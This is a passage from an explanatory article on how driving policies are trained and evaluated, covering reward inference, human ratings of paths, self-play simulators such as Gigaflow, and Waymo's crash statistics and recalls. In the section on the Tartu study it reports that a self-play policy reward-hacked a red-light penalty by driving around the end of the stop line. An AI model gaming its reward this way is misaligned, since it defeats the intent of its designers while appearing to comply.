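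The second obstacle is the assumed link between what people want and what they do. Most algorithms are designed as if people choose the best action, or choose better actions more often than worse ones. But people take risks inconsistently and give too much weight to the next few minutes. Researchers have built some of these tendencies into their algorithms, but Skalse and Abate argue that no model of human behaviour will be completely accurate. They also cite experiments in which the wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward.

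#### Separating wants from mistakes

It might seem possible to learn a person's mistakes and her objective together, from enough recordings. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that it isn't. They divide a person into a reward, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions:

behaviour = planner(reward)

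Recordings show how a person drives, but not what she wants or how good she is at getting it. A driver who always brakes late at a certain junction may like braking late and be good at getting what she wants. She may instead hate it, but always act against her own wishes. Or she may want nothing in particular and brake late automatically. All three explanations predict the same braking on every trip, so no number of recordings would let us tell which is correct.

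Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do in such cases, doesn't help here. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner pick the worst option instead of the best turns the first explanation into the second, and adds hardly any complexity. An explanation in which the driver wants to do everything she does may be simpler than the true one, because it leaves out her mistakes.

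The argument leaves open the possibility of knowing what people want. A passenger would immediately dismiss the idea that the driver hates braking late and does it out of perfect incompetence, because the passenger already knows things about people, such as that they generally don't want to crash. An engineer has to build in such assumptions, and the inferred objective will be only as good as they are.

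#### A habit that has outlived its purpose

These assumptions are hardest to get right for behaviour that serves no present goal. A driver who learned to pump the brake pedal before cars had anti-lock brakes may still do it in a modern car, where it makes the stop longer.

A cloned policy would copy the driver's habit of pumping the brakes. An algorithm that assumes she is good at getting what she wants would infer that she values something besides stopping quickly, perhaps a moment of rest between presses. To recognize the pumping as a leftover from an older car, the algorithm would need to allow for this kind of mistake. Nothing in a recording of her current car would suggest that explanation, though she might well give it in a sentence if asked.

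A driver could not explain why her pupils widen slightly during a difficult merge, and the widening may have no purpose. An algorithm that infers an objective from every movement would still assign some value to wider pupils. A reward function describes this kind of reflex poorly, so an engineer who wanted to reproduce it would do better to copy the response directly.

### Judging instead of showing

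People can often recognise good performance that they can neither describe nor demonstrate. The best-known early example is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. Nobody could control the robot's joints well enough to demonstrate one, and a reward for it is awkward to write. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues instead showed people pairs of short clips of the robot and asked which was better.

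Their program looks for a reward function that predicts the answers. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of the two clips, then:

probability that a person prefers A = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

When clip A scores 2 points more than clip B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. If they keep choosing B, the program lowers A's reward. Meanwhile, the robot practises to earn the current reward, and this practice produces new clips for people to compare.

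A human judge can respond to something that the reward function cannot express. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes an attempt to teach the same kind of robot a double backflip with 300 human answers. A reward function that scored each moment separately failed, because a robot upside down in its first flip looks like one upside down in its second. The robot learned the double backflip once the reward could also depend on earlier moments.

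Learning from human judgements doesn't remove causal confusion either. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reports experiments on three robot tasks in which rewards learned from comparisons relied on the wrong features, even with many comparisons.

### Rating five seconds of driving

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Waymo applied human judgement to rare and difficult traffic situations. They searched millions of miles of recorded driving and selected 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, including ones with a falling scooter or a flock of birds in the road. Such situations make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving.

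In each clip they rated, trained raters first found the moment when the car had to make a decision. A computer model generated up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and a selection procedure usually cut these to fewer than 12. The raters chose three paths, at least one of them good, and scored each out of 10. They took off 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They could deduct more when a path had several faults.

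The Rater Feedback Score then compares a policy's planned path with the three rated ones, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. At 11 metres per second or more, a plan counts as matching a rated path if, after 3 seconds, it is within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres forwards or backwards. After 5 seconds, the limits are 1.8 and 7.2 metres. A matching plan gets the full mark. Outside the limits, the mark falls quickly:

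score = rater's mark × 0.1^(d − 1)

Here d is the distance from the rated path divided by the limit. If the rated path has a mark of 10 and the plan is 5 metres too far forward after 3 seconds, d is 1.25 and the score is 5.6. The policy receives the best of its scores against the three paths, averaged over the two times, with a minimum of 4.

*NTR* (2026) uses the same measure but describes one step differently, giving the plan the mark of the nearest rated path. A plan that lies within the limits of both a path marked 10 and a path marked 5, but is closer to the path marked 5, would get 5 under this description and 10 under the other.

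#### What raters recognise

Researchers usually score a cloned policy by its average distance from the path the human drove. Xu and colleagues found that this distance was only mildly related to the raters' judgements across 19 systems. One system was among the closest to the human path, but raters scored it lower than most, and another had the opposite result. A policy that passes an obstacle on the left may be as good as a driver who passed it on the right, but it scores badly on distance.

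Ratings also work as a training objective. A system called Poutine used the Rater Feedback Score as its reward and scored 7.99, while AutoVLA, which used distance from the human path, scored 7.56. The two systems also differed in their training data, so the gap may not be due entirely to the reward.

The raters' instructions mention "overly conservative braking" and hesitation but don't specify how hard the braking or how long the hesitation must be, so the raters decide for themselves. They can also accept a car putting two wheels off the road to avoid an accident, which an automatic score would usually penalise, and they can judge a car's response to a flock of birds, although nobody has written a formula for doing so.

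However, the marking scheme raises the problem of weights again. The standard deduction for a near miss is 2 points, the same as for one unnecessary press of the brake plus one needless lane change, though few passengers would consider these equally bad. Raters can deduct more when faults occur together, but this may not correct the balance for a single serious fault.

#### What raters miss

The raters see a line drawn on a video and never feel the car move. The earlier worked example of braking compared a stop that ends with a lurch with one that ends smoothly. Every passenger could feel the difference, but the two cars are always within about 10 centimetres of each other. The score allows a difference of several metres at that speed, so it doesn't distinguish the two stops.

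Nobody drives the rated paths either. The other vehicles in the clip move as they did when it was recorded, even if the new path might have changed their behavior. A driver who edges forward to claim a gap relies on someone else giving way, and a fixed recording can't show whether that would have happened. The score also covers only five seconds. Xu and colleagues chose this kind of test because simulating realistic camera images for a whole drive would have required too many resources.

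A program can rate far more paths than people can. Each recorded scene contains only the path the human driver took, with no rating of the alternatives. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) describes a system that constructs other paths, scores them with an evaluation program and trains on the scores, including those of paths that failed. In use, it chooses among 64 candidates at each moment. This training includes the examples of failure that human recordings lack, but the evaluation program uses a formula with six components, so engineers are again relying on someone's choice of what to measure.

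*Improving While Deployed* (2026) describes a method for training a driving system on the judgements of people sitting in the car. When a person takes over, the method treats the six seconds before the takeover as an example of what to avoid and the person's driving afterwards as an example to copy. It also copies the system's own driving when nobody intervened. The method doesn't assess whether the person's path was better than the one the system had planned, because the system never finished its plan and nobody knows how it would have ended.

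Someone in the driver's seat can feel a lurch and see how other drivers respond, and she may reach for the wheel before she could say what is wrong. But the recording shows only that she took over. She may have noticed a cyclist the system had missed, or she may have been nervous about a manoeuvre that would have ended safely. In both cases, training will discourage the system's driving in the six seconds before she took over.

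## Practising in simulation against copies of itself

A passenger can judge a driverless car only on the trips she rides along for, and recordings of human driving are slow to collect. A simulator can produce years of driving in an hour. In self-play, copies of one policy drive all the simulated cars, and the policy learns from the problems the copies cause one another.

### How self-play works

A round of training usually goes like this:

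1. The simulator places some cars on a map and gives each one a destination.
2. Every car receives a list of what is near it, such as the road edges and the positions and speeds of other vehicles. The list leaves out where the others are going.
3. The same neural network chooses an action for each car, using that car's own list.
4. Each car collects rewards for its own driving.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the network, and every car uses the new version in the next round.

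At first the cars move almost at random. As the network improves, the cars around each car also drive better, and nobody has to write a model of how other drivers behave.

Self-play needs a huge amount of practice, so most researchers give the cars lists of objects instead of camera images. One such simulator runs 390,000 steps a second on a single graphics processor, while a version that Rowe and colleagues built to draw simple images runs 50,000. They found this too slow for training a large image-based policy directly by self-play, so they first trained a teacher that didn't need images.

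### Why arriving safely is not enough

In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, and a policy that keeps beating copies of itself becomes hard for anyone to beat. Drivers mostly need to coordinate. Suppose two cars meet on an unmarked road, and each gets 1 point for passing and loses 1 for a crash:

| | Other car keeps to its left | Other car keeps to its right |
|---|---|---|
| **Car keeps to its left** | 1 | −1 |
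| **Car keeps to its right** | −1 | 1 |

Copies of one policy can get the maximum score by all keeping left or all keeping right, and chance events early in training may decide which side they settle on. A policy that learned to keep left would drive perfectly among its copies but collide with human drivers in France, who keep right.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) write in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that a car rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might learn to get there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. They add that self-play agents have developed private conventions in the card game Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy, and then coordinated poorly with people.

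### Gigaflow

The largest test of self-play for driving comes from Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built a simulator called Gigaflow and used it to train a policy on 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years, of driving. This took less than ten days on eight graphics processors. Up to 150 road users shared each simulated world, and none of the training data came from human drivers.

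The policy learned several skills that nobody had described to it. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After about 3 million km of training, cars in the far lane sometimes managed to merge. After 90 million km, all the cars got through reliably. The reward had no term for merging, which engineers find awkward to score by hand. The cars learned to merge because those that did it badly crashed or got stuck.

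Gigaflow's reward did include many other instructions, however. It had nine terms, covering:

- reaching waypoints and the destination
- collisions
- leaving the road
- uncomfortable acceleration and jerk
- driving in the lane's direction and near its centre
- keeping moving
- reversing
- crossing a stop line at a red light
- time spent on the way

Gigaflow's map gave each lane a direction, and the reward penalised driving against it, so the cars didn't have to discover which side of the road to use.

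The designers also had to account for the discount on later rewards, because a car facing a long red light might get more reward by running it, taking the penalty and arriving sooner. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept every red light in training to 10 seconds or less, so that waiting was always worthwhile for a car with a large red-light penalty. They report that the trained cars also waited at longer lights.

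#### Varied drivers

To keep the policy from relying on identical partners, Gigaflow gave each car its own randomly chosen reward weights. A car with a small collision penalty drove aggressively, and a few cars would drive against traffic. Each car had access to its own weights but not to those of other cars. The simulator also occasionally blinded up to 5% of cars to other vehicles, and it caused up to 10% to brake sharply for no reason.

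Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the trained policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents, counting any collision or departure from the road. For reference, they cite an American average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But every other car in this test was a copy of the same policy, set to drive as safely as possible. The researchers had also removed the random disturbances to the cars' movement and made each car perceive vehicles as slightly larger than they were. The result shows that the policy was very consistent among copies of itself, but it is little evidence of how the policy would drive among people.

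In a second, more informative test, the policy drove through 44,097 short scenes from real streets while simple rule-based programs drove the other cars. It had 187 collisions. The researchers reviewed them all and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. Most of the others happened because a rule-based car swerved into it or because the scene began with vehicles already overlapping.

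### Does more practice help with unfamiliar traffic?

Distelzweig and colleagues trained policies by self-play without Gigaflow's varied rewards. They saved versions at intervals over 100 billion steps of training and measured how often each one caused a collision. The policy with a simple reward had a collision rate near zero throughout when tested against its own copies. The rate was about ten times as high against rule-based cars and did not fall steadily with more training. A richer reward, with terms for comfort and lane keeping, widened the gap.

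They also compared planners on 1,000 scenes they chose because the road users got in one another's way. The score, out of 100, combines safe arrival, comfort and lane keeping.

| Who drives the other cars | Self-play policy | Rule-based planner |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 59.5 | 29.1 |
| A model trained on human driving | 48.5 | 30.4 |
| Simple lane-following rules | 46.7 | 24.0 |
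| Replayed human drivers | 38.8 | 20.6 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the self-play policy overfitted, meaning it adapted too closely to the traffic it trained with. The collision rates support this. The scores are weaker evidence, because the rule-based planner also got its worst score among replayed human drivers, even though it had never trained with any traffic. Replayed traffic may be harder because it can't react. The self-play policy also beat the rule-based planner in every row.

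Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's varied drivers with narrowing the gap. That is plausible, but Gigaflow also trained for ten times as many steps, so comparing the two projects can't separate the effect of variety from that of scale. Designers who vary the rewards also have to tune how much each weight varies.

### Adding 30 minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tried to get the missing conventions from recordings instead. Their reward gives a car 1 point for reaching its destination, takes away 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and gives nothing for anything else.

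They first trained a cloned policy on a small sample of human driving. The 30-minute version used 200 clips of nine seconds each, recorded while expert drivers were driving Waymo's cars by hand. They then froze this clone and trained a new policy by self-play, with a penalty for departing from what the clone would do:

penalty = 0.075 × average of Σ c(a) × ln(c(a) / p(a))

Here c(a) is the probability that the clone would choose action a, p(a) is the probability that the new policy would choose it, and Σ means the sum over all possible actions. Suppose the clone, approaching a junction, has a 90% chance of braking and a 10% chance of carrying on. A policy with the same probabilities has a sum of zero. If the policy is equally likely to brake or carry on, the sum is 0.37, and if it brakes 10% of the time, the sum is 1.76.

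The policy can still depart from the clone when the extra reward outweighs the penalty. This matters because the clone drives badly on its own. The 30-minute clone reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of test scenes, while the policy trained with its help did so in 97%. The penalty also applies in any situation the new policy gets into, so training covers mistakes the human drivers never made.

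The main test used 10,000 Waymo scenes that the researchers had kept out of training. The policy drove one car, and all the other road users repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as the car's fault if the other vehicle was in front of it and the car was moving towards that vehicle.

| Method | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
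| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Self-play with clone | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with clone | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with clone | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with clone | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of human driving, the combined method caused a third as many collisions as self-play alone and fewer than half as many as the imitation model, which had learned from 2,500 times as much human driving. Its collisions were also milder. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 24 km/h fell from 23% to 2%.

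But the car also left the road more than twice as often as with self-play alone. The proportion of drives with no failure hardly changed, at 96.7% for self-play alone and 96.8% with 30 minutes of human data. Most passengers would accept this trade, since running over a kerb is usually better than hitting another car.

#### How little human data is it?

The researchers also took the roads, starting positions and destinations for the self-play scenes from up to 50,000 recorded traffic clips, which the 30-minute figure doesn't include. When Cornelisse and colleagues used only ten clips, the car caused a collision in 14% of test scenes, even with the 30-minute clone. Starting positions and destinations are easier to collect than good driving, but they still give the policy information about where real people drive and where they are going.

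The combined method's advantage over imitation also disappears in difficult traffic. In the 200 scenes where the car's path crossed other people's most often, the combined method caused collisions in 2.6% of drives with 30 minutes of human data and 2.8% with three hours, compared with 2.7% for the imitation model and 4.9% for self-play alone. Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the policy met too few hard encounters in training, because most of the clips contain little interaction. *Pictura* (2026) mentions a possible remedy from earlier work, a teacher program that invents difficult but solvable scenes.

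Replayed traffic is also an imperfect substitute for people. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies directly against it, those policies caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of replay tests, but their collision rate among copies of themselves was 0.8% to 1.2%. A policy can therefore do very well in replay tests by learning to avoid traffic that never reacts.

### What the human data supplies

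Much of the clone's effect is on the cars' pace. In this training, a reward loses 1% of its value for every tenth of a second the car takes to earn it. Cars trained by self-play alone finished their short drives in 3.8 seconds on average, which made arriving worth 0.99³⁸ = 0.68 points. With the clone's help they took 6.4 seconds, which made it worth 0.53. The faster drive earns more under this simple reward as long as it doesn't end in a crash, but people usually don't try to save every second if they will arrive on time.

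With self-play alone, the car was on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the human driver's position along the route, but only 2.4 metres to one side of the human's path. Adding the clone cut these distances to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. In videos of the drives, Cornelisse and colleagues also saw the car leave larger gaps, stop cutting in and give way more often at junctions. They did not have to specify how large a polite gap should be to get this behaviour.

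*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) had used a similar penalty with a much larger model of human driving. The penalty raised self-play's realism score, which compares simulated traffic with recordings, from 0.710 to 0.741. The best imitation model scored 0.766. With the penalty in place, removing the reward for reaching the destination did not make the driving less realistic.

They also tried rewarding each car for actions that were likely under the human model, but this barely helped. If 60% of drivers pass an obstacle on the left and 40% on the right, a reward for likely actions pushes every car to the left, whereas the penalty keeps the split close to 60/40.

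A realism score can penalise a good alternative to what the human driver did, just as measuring the distance from that driver's path can. In one scene that Chang and colleagues describe, the recorded driver turned into a car park, and their simulated car lost marks for going straight on.

### Red lights and stop signs in Tartu

Some conventions are laws, and a designer can try to write those into the reward. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use them. They followed Gigaflow's approach, including its varied reward weights, but on a much smaller scale. Their main policy trained on 57 years of driving and scored 29 on a set of routes in the CARLA simulator. Gigaflow's policy had scored 93 on those routes, but it had the advantage of training on altered versions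 of CARLA's maps.

The researchers examined 110 cases where their policy broke CARLA's red-light rule and found two very different causes. In about 16% of them, the policy was reward hacking. The reward penalised crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car moved into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and went through the red light without a penalty.

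The other 84% came mostly from a mismatch between two definitions of running a red light. In training, a car broke the rule if any part of it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA's test also penalises a car that has crossed the line legally but has not fully entered the junction when the light changes. The policy had learned only the training rule. A designer who saw only the total number of violations might conclude that the policy ignored red lights and raise the penalty. A higher penalty would not correct the mismatch and might encourage more cars to drive round the line.

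Stop signs produced a third kind of fault. Tartu's map does not distinguish stop signs from the much more common give-way signs, so Sisask and colleagues did not penalise cars for failing to stop. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, the car had nobody to give way to and drove on. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The cars had mostly learned to give way at stop signs, but not to follow the rule that drivers must stop even at an empty junction.

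#### Who gives way?

The researchers then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car waiting to join from a side road with a give-way line. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them, even though it had priority. When the researchers hid the line from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one case. The cars had learned to settle who goes first without relying on the give-way line.

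The policy was also inconsistent at pedestrian crossings. It stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of tests. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it usually drove behind them instead of stopping, and in 15% of tests it drove across in front of them. The pedestrians in training followed fixed paths, so they never hesitated or jumped back because of a car. *SHRED* (2026) describes a system that trains pedestrians and cyclists alongside the cars, each with their own ways of moving and their own rewards. Crossing habits could develop in such a system, though they might differ from those of people in Tartu.

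#### Learning the feel of a car

Practice can also fit a policy too closely to one simulator. Early versions of the Tartu policy took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, because the simulator put no limit on the tyres' grip. After adding a limit, Sisask and colleagues multiplied every steering and acceleration command by a hidden number between 0.9 and 1.1, which differed from car to car. A command to steer 10 degrees might turn the wheels 9 degrees in one car and 11 in another.

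Without this variation, the policy steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress. The variation forced it to correct its driving based on how the car responded. Human drivers do much the same in an unfamiliar car, usually without being able to say what they changed.

### Which skills can practice teach?

It helps to predict what self-play will teach by considering what would happen if every car on the road switched to a different habit overnight. If they all stopped braking for obstacles, they would crash, so a reward that penalises crashes is enough to teach braking. The same goes for judging a gap, merging and moving into the correct lane before a turn, which the Tartu policy managed in 127 of 128 tests. Designers didn't have to describe these skills, which are largely the automatic ones that drivers find hardest to put into words.

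If all the cars switched from keeping right to keeping left, or if main-road traffic always gave way to side roads, everyone could still arrive safely. The reward doesn't favour the human convention over these alternatives, so someone has to specify that convention separately. At an empty junction with a stop sign, the reward favours ignoring the sign, because stopping takes time and prevents no collision.

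Drivers can state many of these conventions because they had to learn them for a test, but turning them into a reward is harder. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way for a program to decide whether a car gave way at a line, though a driving examiner would see it at once. They suggest adding human driving data, as Cornelisse and colleagues did.

That would work only if the policy could see what the human drivers were responding to. In the experiments by Cornelisse and colleagues, the cars' lists left out traffic lights, so the clone couldn't see the red lights that human drivers stopped for.

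## How learned control holds up in new conditions

A driving policy trained without traffic lights will encounter them on its first trip through a real city. Its designers know about that gap, but they can't list everything else a car may come across over millions of trips, so they also need some idea of how the policy will drive in conditions they didn't plan for.

Physical novelty changes what the controls do or what the sensors receive. On ice, the same pressure on the brake pedal slows a car much less, and a full load of passengers and luggage can also lengthen the stop. Situational novelty is a rare event, such as a motorway lane closure that began an hour ago. Social novelty is a change in what other people expect, such as a driver from Stockholm would notice when first driving in Naples.

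These categories overlap. For example, a police officer's hand signals are both a rare sight and a matter of convention. Distinguishing the categories is still useful, because a remedy for one, such as winter tyres for icy roads, may do nothing for another.

### Policies that look the same until conditions change

A policy that brakes when the brake lights of the car ahead come on and one that brakes when that car starts to look larger can score equally well, even on recordings that the engineers kept back for testing. Training is underspecified when it could produce any of several policies that do equally well on such a test but behave differently in other conditions.

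D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argued that this is a common reason why learned systems fail in use. Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. In the first weeks, when nearly everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows at a rate of:

growth rate = β − 1/D

Here β measures how quickly the disease spreads from an infected person, and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. A disease with β = 1.3 and D = 1 and one with β = 0.4 and D = 10 both grow at a rate of 0.3 per day, so the early case numbers fit both equally well. But in the standard epidemic model, the first disease peaks with about 3% of the population infected at once and the second with about 40%. A program that fits the model to early data may return either pair of values, depending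 on its starting guess.

D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network on the same pictures with the same program, changing only the random numbers. They tested the copies on ordinary pictures and severely damaged versions. The spread in the table is the standard deviation between copies.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Spread between copies |
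|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

A copy's score on ordinary pictures barely predicted its score on damaged ones, so an engineer who kept the copy with the best ordinary score would in effect be choosing at random for accuracy on pixelated pictures. Larger networks trained on much more data were more accurate on damaged pictures, but their copies still varied far more on those pictures than on ordinary ones.

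None of these experiments involved driving. The one closest to an engineer's situation used ten copies of a network that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in training than on photographs from familiar types. A company that installs its driving software in a new model of car takes a similar risk, and has to test the software there to find out how well it works. Waymo, for example, began driving the Hyundai IONIQ 5 autonomously in 2026 with a specialist on board.

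When training is underspecified, a sound policy and a bad one score equally well, so training may produce either. In de Haan and colleagues' dashboard light example, by contrast, training favours the wrong cue. Engineers can check for underspecification by training several copies of a system and testing them in deliberately altered conditions. If the copies behave differently, training has not determined some important part of their behaviour. Agreement is less informative, since all the copies may share the same fault.

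### Human drivers have to recalibrate too

People don't drive every car perfectly at the first attempt, so it would be unfair to hold these systems to that standard. In *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016) changed the steering of a real car to see how experienced drivers would cope. The steering ratio went from 15:1 to 2:1, so turning the steering wheel 30 degrees moved the front wheels by 15 degrees instead of 2.

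Kubota (2016) describes a study in which 22 people each drove a 15-second course on a test track at Stanford University. The course had a straight and a lane change, and the car drove itself back to the start after each run. Each driver made four ordinary runs, then ten with altered steering and six with the original steering restored.

The researchers warned the drivers about the change in steering, and the drivers could try the wheel on the straight before they had to change lanes. Those with the new steering ratio still wobbled as they turned the wheel too far or not far enough, though they never missed the lane change. When the original ratio returned, they had to adapt again and at first turned the wheel too little. Drivers did not have to adapt in this way when the force needed to turn the wheel changed.

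A correct description of the new steering did not immediately give drivers in the Stanford experiment the skill to use it. *Drivers Fail To Calibrate To Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving* (Mole, Markkula and colleagues, 2019) reports that their steering returned to normal over one to two minutes.

Mole and colleagues tested whether people can adapt just by watching. They put 20 drivers in a simulator that steered itself round a bend for 10 to 12 seconds and then handed over control. In some trials the ground moved past 50% faster or slower than it should, so that 30 mph looked like 45 or 15. Drivers who saw this false speed while steering took a slightly different line through the bend. When the false speed appeared only while the car was steering itself, it had no reliable effect on how they steered afterwards.

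The drivers might have adapted while watching and then readapted as soon as they took over. Mole and colleagues think this is unlikely, because in earlier experiments the effect of a false speed took a few seconds to develop. People more likely recalibrate by steering and seeing how the car responds.

A policy can learn to adapt in a similar way if it trains on cars that respond differently, as the Tartu policy did. But those cars differed by only 10% either way, while the Stanford drivers adapted to steering seven and a half times as sensitive.

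This way of recovering works well in new physical conditions, because the driver can tell at once from the car's movement that she has turned the wheel too far. It helps much less with social mistakes. A driver who passes a stopped school bus feels nothing unusual through the steering wheel, and if no child steps out, she may never learn that she did anything wrong.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (about 437 million km) without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

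| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

For serious injuries, this works out at about three crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with an expected 404, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The improvement was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. The 88 include crashes where another driver hit the Waymo car from behind.

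Waymo's analysts took the crash figures for human drivers from police reports and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They adjusted the injury figures to include the estimated 32% of human drivers' injury crashes that police never hear about. They didn't adjust the figures for serious-injury or airbag crashes in this way, which if anything makes human drivers look better.

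In an earlier, peer-reviewed version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. The latest reductions are 93% and 86%, so the advantage has lasted as the distance has grown almost fivefold.

The human average includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and people in old cars. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re accounted for the age of the cars, though not the state of the drivers, by comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those for recent human-driven cars. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims.

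The comparison also leaves out some conditions in which a learned policy might struggle. It covers surface streets and excludes motorways. None of the five areas gets appreciable snow, and Waymo's cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped, as Quartz (2026) notes. The cars can also ask a human for advice by remote link. Waymo does not yet have enough miles for a separate statistical test of deaths.

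Within those limits, the driving seems to carry over well from one city to another. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. But this is a weak test of driving among unfamiliar customs. All five cities are in one country, and Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo tests in phases on public roads as it expands. The crash rates therefore don't settle Collins's question of whether a machine can pick up local customs unaided.

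### Failures that crash figures miss

Waymo has also recalled its software repeatedly since late 2025. For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the cars may go. Most of the failures behind these recalls caused no collision, so they hardly affect the crash figures.

In one recall, a Waymo car on a faster road might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane too flooded to drive through, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Deep water can make a car lose control. The fault was in how the cars responded to the water after detecting it. NHTSA reports that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as a temporary measure.

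#### Closed motorway lanes

Roadworks are a situational novelty because they can put workers in a lane that was open the day before. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in the Phoenix area six times in April 2026. In May, seven more cars drove between the cones of a lane closure near San Francisco.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes: the cars sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway. A car with the second fault may have recognised the cones. Its designers had the same kind of trouble as someone setting the weights in a reward function, because avoiding hazards is a good aim but giving it too much weight can lead a car into a closed lane.

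Waymo began updating the software on June 16 and returned to motorways on June 25, according to the recall record *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*. The problem later came back. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. In another incident, a Waymo car drove onto the hard shoulder to try to get past police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock.

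California banned Waymo from its motorways from November 11, and the company then stopped using them nationwide. It had been driving on motorways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A new recall covers all 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November Waymo was still working on a permanent fix. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

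These are only counts, and working out how often the cars fail at roadworks would also require the number of closures they passed correctly. A fair comparison with human drivers, who also sometimes drive into closed lanes, would need the same figures for them.

#### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to wait when a school bus stops for children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus but set off again too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the error to an August 2025 update that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had designed the cars not to get in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, and this had caused no such trouble before the update. Afterward, a waiting car could wrongly register that it was blocking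 the bus and move off to clear the way.

Both rules were reasonable, and the designers could state them, but they had not made sure that waiting for the children always came first. The fault affected 3,067 vehicles, whereas one person's misunderstanding of a rule doesn't spread to other drivers. Waymo was also able to correct all the vehicles within two weeks, finishing by November 17, 2025. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

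On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus for a different reason. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

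Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop, so people can't be relied on to follow this rule. One bus is too little evidence to tell whether Waymo's cars break it more often than people do.

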